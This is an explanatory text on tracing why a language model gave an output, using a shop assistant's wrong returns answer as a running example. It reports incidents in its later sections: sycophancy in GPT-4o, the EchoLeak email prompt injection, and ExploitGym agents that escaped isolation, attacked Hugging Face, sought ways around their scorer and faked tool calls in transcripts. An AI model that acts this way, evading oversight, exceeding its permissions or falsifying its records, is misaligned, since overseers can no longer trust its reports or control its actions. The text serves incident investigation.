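Assistant 1 copies the period from the pages. Assistant 2 states a period whenever it has a returns page, but its training biases it towards 30 days. Any method that only removes pages gives both assistants the same scores, because the first three rows are identical. After the correction, Assistant 1 almost never says "30 days", while Assistant 2 still says it to most customers.

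The staff can find out which assistant they have by correcting the pages in a copy of the prompt and generating 20 answers. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test. They argue that once an analyst has defined the task, running the model repeatedly can work better than many complex attribution methods. Each proposed change needs its own test, but attribution scores can help the staff decide which changes to try first.

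### Causes in training

Some causes of an output aren't in the input. Ezell and colleagues separate system factors, which stay the same from one use to the next, from contextual factors such as the user's request and search results. Training data, human feedback and learning methods are system factors. The system prompt is one too, but unlike the others it is part of the input, so an analyst can remove it and measure the effect.

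An April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write responses, rating them with several reward signals, and making highly rated responses more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't report an experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

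Suppose a user asks both versions of the model whether her poem is any good, and the probability of "It's brilliant" rises from 0.05 before the update to 0.60 after it, an increase of 2.48 in log-probability. The prompt can't explain the increase because it is the same both times. An attribution method applied to the new version would still return scores, and the poem might well get the highest one, since the praise depends on the prompt containing a poem. To find the effect of the update, an analyst has to compare the two models on the same prompt.

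A change to the input can reduce a problem that began in training. On the Sunday after the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the flattery, and the next day it began restoring the previous model. If such a change works, that doesn't show that the old system prompt caused the problem. Training and input can also act together. OpenAI found that stored information about a user sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this happened generally.

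A later case shows how a correct attribution to the prompt can be incomplete. After the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and similar creatures unusually often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that responses written with the optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as other responses. The personality was set by a system prompt that asked for playful language, so an ablation test on one of these responses would probably have given that prompt a high score.

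But the prompt explained only part of the habit. OpenAI compared responses to the same training tasks and found that, in 76.2 percent of the datasets it examined, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin". As mentions increased during training with the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never launched with the personality. Removing the prompt reduced the habit in one model but couldn't undo what later models had already learned.

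OpenAI found this cause by counting words across many conversations and examining its training process. The shop can't do the same for a rented model. If the assistant says "30 days" with no returns page in its input, the staff can report that the page wasn't needed, but they can't tell which training texts or ratings led to that answer.

### Influence, reasons and intentions

When people ask why someone said something, they usually want to know the person's reason. An attribution score gives only the size of an effect, which several different processes can produce. Removing pages A and B might make "30 days" less likely because the model interpreted them as the shop's policy, or because 30 appeared twice in the prompt and the model favours recent numbers.

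The staff can test the second possibility by replacing the pages with text that uses "30" for something else, such as "We have 30 shops" and "Gift cards start at 30 euros". If "30 days" stays likely, the model can probably produce the figure without a returns policy. If it becomes unlikely, it is more plausible that the model used the policy, though other features of the original pages could still matter.

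Ezell and colleagues also treat an agent's input separately from errors in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. A high score for page A doesn't show which of these errors the model made, or whether it made one at all. The score could be the same whether the model accurately repeated a false return period from the page or misread a sentence about refunds, so the staff also have to read the page.

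Statements about intention need still more evidence. "The assistant ignored the correct policy" suggests that the model had the policy and passed over it, but the search may never have retrieved it. A high score for a planted instruction shows that the instruction made the action more likely, not that the model intended to help an attacker.

### From one output to a general claim

The drop of 2.25 for pages A and B is specific to one answer, one prompt and one version of the model. Nguyen argues that a score has no fixed meaning apart from the question it is used to answer. Another customer might ask about boots bought in a sale, and the search might return different pages. Even with the same pages, a longer conversation could change their effect.

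To claim that outdated pages drive the assistant's answers about returns in general, the staff would need to test a random sample of logged answers and decide beforehand how large a drop counts. If they tested only one answer and the outdated pages drove it, the 95 percent Wilson interval for the share of all answers about returns that those pages drive would run from about 21 to 100 percent. If the pages drove all 30 answers in a random sample, the interval would run from about 89 to 100 percent. The result would apply only to the kinds of questions and the period that the sample covered.

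An average score can hide the answers that need attention. An average drop of about 0.2 could mean that the pages have a small effect on every answer, or that they cause a drop of 2.25 in one answer in eleven and none in the others. The staff should therefore report how many answers the pages affected, as well as the average drop.

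## Reviewing an output after the fact and reporting the finding

Attribution scores cover only the text in the prompt, so they can't be the whole of a review. When the customer complains on 7 April, the staff have to find out what caused the answer of 2 March and write it down. They can work in this order:

1. Preserve the record.
2. Rebuild the timeline.
3. List the candidate causes.
4. Test each cause by re-running the prompt with and without it.
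5. Score the parts of the cause that made a difference.
6. Report the finding and its uncertainty.

If reviewers started with the attribution scores, they would compare pages A, B and C and might never check whether a new system prompt had gone live a week earlier.

### From the complaint to the candidate causes

The staff save record 48213, the search index and each page's edit history before anyone corrects page A. They can refund the customer straight away, because the shop gave her the wrong period regardless of the cause.

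Next they put the events in order. The dates before 2 March are new to the example, and also invented.

| Date | Event | Where the staff found it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | The shop shortens the return period from 30 to 14 days, but nobody edits pages A and B | Policy file, page histories |
| 23 February | Version 12 of the system prompt goes live | Audit trail |
| 2 March | The assistant answers "30 days" | Record 48213 |
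| 30 March | The customer sends the shoes back | Order system |
| 7 April | She complains | Complaint |

A timeline can make a suspected cause less likely before anyone re-runs the model. If the log shows that the assistant also told customers "30 days" on 16 February, before version 12 went live, version 12 is an unlikely cause.

For the list of candidates, Ezell and colleagues offer three categories, which they adapted from the way investigators analyse accidents in fields such as aviation:

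- **System factors** are the same in every use, such as the training, the system prompt and the scaffolding.
- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular use: how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information reached it.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible faults in how the agent observed its input, understood it, decided what to do or carried out the action. The term doesn't imply a human-like mind.

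Cognitive errors cause the harm most directly, but they arise from the other two kinds of factor, so "the model misunderstood the page" is an incomplete explanation. The categories overlap, and they are useful mainly for identifying different repairs, often made by different people. For example, if a malicious web page takes over an agent, the developer can improve the filtering of the agent's input, and the company using the agent can block the site.

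The staff come up with six candidates and test each one.

| Candidate cause | Category | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages A and B give the old period | Contextual (information) | Remove both pages | "30 days" falls from 19 to 2 of 20 answers |
| The search missed a correct page | Contextual (tools) | Look through the saved index | No page gave 14 days |
| Version 12 of the system prompt | System (system prompt) | Restore version 11 | 18 of 20 answers still say "30 days" |
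| The software cut or altered a page | System (scaffolding) | Compare the logged prompt with the saved pages | The texts match |
| The model learned "30 days" in training | System (training data) | Read the answers written without pages A and B | 2 of 20 say "30 days" |
| The model misread the pages | Cognitive (understanding) | Read the pages, then change both to 14 days | Both pages state a 30-day return period; after the change, no answer says "30 days" |

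The result for version 12 rules out only a large effect, since 20 runs would probably miss a fall from 95 to 80 percent. The test for training is also indirect, because it shows that the model sometimes produces the figure without the pages but doesn't show where the model learned it.

Without the right records, a review can end with only a list of likely factors. Ezell and colleagues illustrate this with EchoLeak, a weakness researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal private data. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could name a likely factor in each category: the scaffolding didn't filter the email, an attacker had written it, and the model followed the hidden instructions. They couldn't tell whether the model had failed to distinguish those instructions from a user's request, or had identified them as malicious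 and complied anyway. They wanted the logs, the reasoning text and a record of Microsoft's changes to find out which had happened and whether the repair was adequate.

### The written finding

Pages A and B made the difference, so the staff score them separately and confirm that the shop has to correct both. The finding could read:

> On 2 March 2026, the assistant told a customer that she could return her shoes within 30 days, but the correct period was 14 days. The assistant's input contained two outdated help pages that gave 30 days and no page that gave 14. Staff re-ran the saved prompt on the same model version. "30 days" appeared in 19 of 20 answers with the two pages and in 2 of 20 without them. The pages made the wrong answer much more likely, and either one alone had nearly the same effect. After staff corrected both pages in a copy of the prompt, none of 20 answers said "30 days",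 though the true rate with the corrected pages could still be as high as 16 percent. Staff tested only one question, and they don't know why the model sometimes says "30 days" without the pages.

Summaries of a finding tend to be shorter and stronger than the original. The next table shows whether the finding supports some sentences that a manager might want to use in place of the original wording.

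| Sentence | Does the evidence allow it? |
|---|---|
| "The assistant's input included two outdated pages." | Yes. The logged prompt contains them. |
| "The two pages together made the wrong answer much more likely." | Yes, for this prompt and model version. |
| "Page A caused the mistake." | No. Page B alone would probably have led to the same answer. |
| "Without the pages, the assistant would have been right." | No. Most answers without them may give no period at all. |
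| "Deleting page A fixes the problem." | No. Page B still gives 30 days. |
| "The new system prompt had no effect." | No. The test could have missed a small effect. |
| "The assistant trusted the old policy." | No. The tests measured what it wrote, not an attitude. |

### Grok, May 2025

In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began mentioning an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when users had asked about something else. The replies had little in common except this topic, so the cause was more likely to be something all the conversations shared, such as the model's training or system prompt, than the users' messages.

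A record of changes to the prompt could settle this quickly. In a statement quoted by Ezell and colleagues, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, made in the early morning of 14 May, "which directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The instruction concerned the same subject as the strange replies and came just before them, and every affected conversation would have included it. Attribution scores for one reply might have identified the same instruction, but the change record accounts for all the replies at once.

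The public evidence is weaker than xAI's own. In its statement, xAI did not report a test with and without the instruction, so outsiders had to rely on the company's account, which fits what users saw. xAI also did not say who had made the change or why, though it acknowledged that the person had bypassed its review process. The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts so that outsiders could look for such instructions.

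OpenAI had a harder task a few weeks earlier, when GPT-4o became too flattering. OpenAI had released several training changes in one update, so the record of changes left several possible causes.

### The Hugging Face incident, July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

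Two reviews appeared on 26 August: a technical report from OpenAI, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The second is by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three worked at OpenAI's offices for six days.

The METR team had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. To check whether the collection was complete, the team picked 100 messages at random, looked for the action that produced each one, and concluded that it had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so the team estimated them and checked the method against exact times for 20 actions.

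The two reports suggest several causes, with evidence of different kinds.

| Possible cause | Category | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Contextual | 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 22% that no model had ever solved | OpenAI |
| Persistence | System | Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the board | OpenAI |
| Messages from other agents | Contextual | Participation in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent reported a way in | METR |
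| Rewards in training | System | Attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during one training run, and some earned rewards | OpenAI |
| Minimal system prompt and software | System | With the versions OpenAI gives customers, such behaviour could fall to under 1% of its previous rate | OpenAI |

A task that no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to be mentioned on the board as one that at least one model had solved. But agents with impossible tasks probably also worked for longer, so this figure can't separate the effect of an impossible task from the effect of working longer. The effect of the messages is also hard to isolate, because every agent on the board could read them and there was no similar group that couldn't.

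Only the last row includes a comparison with and without the suspected cause. OpenAI calls the comparison preliminary, and it doesn't show whether the system prompt or the surrounding software mattered, because OpenAI changed both together. It is good evidence about how to prevent such behaviour, but it doesn't explain why the model was inclined to behave that way. OpenAI looks to training for that explanation, and testing it would require training a similar model without the rewards for cheating.

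#### What the agents were after

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the program that scored their work operated.

The sequence of events supports METR's conclusion. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags, so they already had the answers. They had also read the ExploitGym paper and inferred from it that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained in the intended way. They spent the next days looking for ways around this check. Some risked failing their own tasks to send the others information about the scorer.

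The check didn't exist. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test looked only at the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. They seem to have kept going because of a mistaken inference from a document in their input.

METR also had AI agents label the stated motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned information about the scorer or access to it, 89 mentioned finding a solution or records of other runs, and 21 mentioned helping the group. An agent could have several labels, and the investigators had no time to check them carefully. Because the first two counts are so close, the labels show that both aims were common but do little to show which mattered more.

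A model's reasoning text is a self-report, so it can leave out what influenced the model. Here the reasoning fits what the agents did over several days, which makes it more credible than reasoning alone. A direct test would be to tell new agents that the scorer checks only the flag, then see whether fewer of them join an attack. The investigators couldn't run this test on the model behind about 95 percent of the participants because OpenAI deactivated it after the incident. The records therefore support "the agents' reasoning and actions fit an attempt to learn about the scorer" better than "the agents attacked because of the scorer".

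#### What the records left open

The agents had looked for ways to deceive the scorer they imagined. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, METR found tool calls that an agent had faked, so that the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. All the examples it found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but the two reports may refer to different copies of the logs. A hash chain wouldn't have helped, because it protects an entry only after the software has written it.

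The transcripts were also far too long to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the participants. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was analyzing. In one case it described an agent's deceptive action without making clear that the action was deceptive. METR found no sign that the model had lied, but isn't confident that investigators would have noticed a lie.

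According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the outside team to investigate only 7 to 13 July. METR gives 26 June as the formal start, but almost all of its transcripts date from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, before the investigation, METR had called for independent researchers to study the origins of such behaviour.

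OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where the text notes it. It adds that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of its wording, but that it stands by its conclusions.

### What a person affected by a decision can ask for

The shop's customer probably has no legal right to learn why the assistant wrote "30 days", since the assistant only gave her information. A job applicant whom a company rejects with the help of an AI system may have a right to an explanation.

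Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets such a person ask the deployer, here the employer, for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, but not to critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It depends on the rules for high-risk systems, which have been postponed to December 2027, so its practical effect is probably delayed too.

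EU data protection law already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions made without real human involvement. The EU Court of Justice explained what this means on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

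The Court added that it could be enough to tell people to what extent a change in their personal data would have changed the result. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests.

Attribution can supply this kind of comparison. Suppose a job application lists two years of experience, and a hiring assistant recommends rejecting the applicant in 18 of 20 runs. When the employer changes only that figure to four years, the assistant recommends rejection in 3 of 20. The employer can tell the applicant that the assistant would probably have recommended an interview if her application had listed four years of experience. She can understand this explanation, and object if she does have four years.

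The employer should change the figure rather than delete it, because the Court referred to different data, not missing data. A list of attribution scores would be a poor substitute, because the applicant would learn little more from "Experience: 1.7" than from a formula. Asking the model to explain itself is riskier still, because the Court asked for the principles actually applied, and the model's explanation may be plausible without matching them.

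Even a good comparison covers only the assistant's recommendation. If a recruiter made the final decision, Article 86 also requires the employer to explain what part the recommendation played in it. That information must come from the recruiter and the company's records. Analyzing the prompt can't show whether the recruiter followed the recommendation or whether the employer was allowed to use the data. The ruling concerned a credit score, so courts may expect something different from companies that use language models.

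### How readers use attributions

An explanation has to be useful to its readers, and there is limited evidence about how they use attribution scores. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents FeatureSHAP, a method for programmers that divides a prompt into meaningful parts, such as the task description and each requirement, then estimates a Shapley value for each part.

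The researchers surveyed 37 professionals who regularly use language models for programming and had them judge explanations of generated code and of code summaries. The participants found the attributions meaningful and reported that these increased their confidence and helped them make decisions.

That is encouraging, but confidence is only useful when the code is right. A stronger test would include faulty code and count the faults people found with and without the scores. Yin and Neubig measured performance in their experiment with graduate students and found that explanations improved the students' predictions by at most about four percentage points.

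Vitale and colleagues also describe how a reader can misunderstand a low score. If a requirement in the prompt scores close to zero, the model may have ignored it, and the code could be wrong. Or the model may have met the requirement but would have done so without being told. The programmer has to check the code to find out which.

The shop's manager could similarly misread page A's leave-one-out score of 0.05 and conclude that the page was harmless. The staff should therefore describe the effect of removing both pages instead of listing a score for each.
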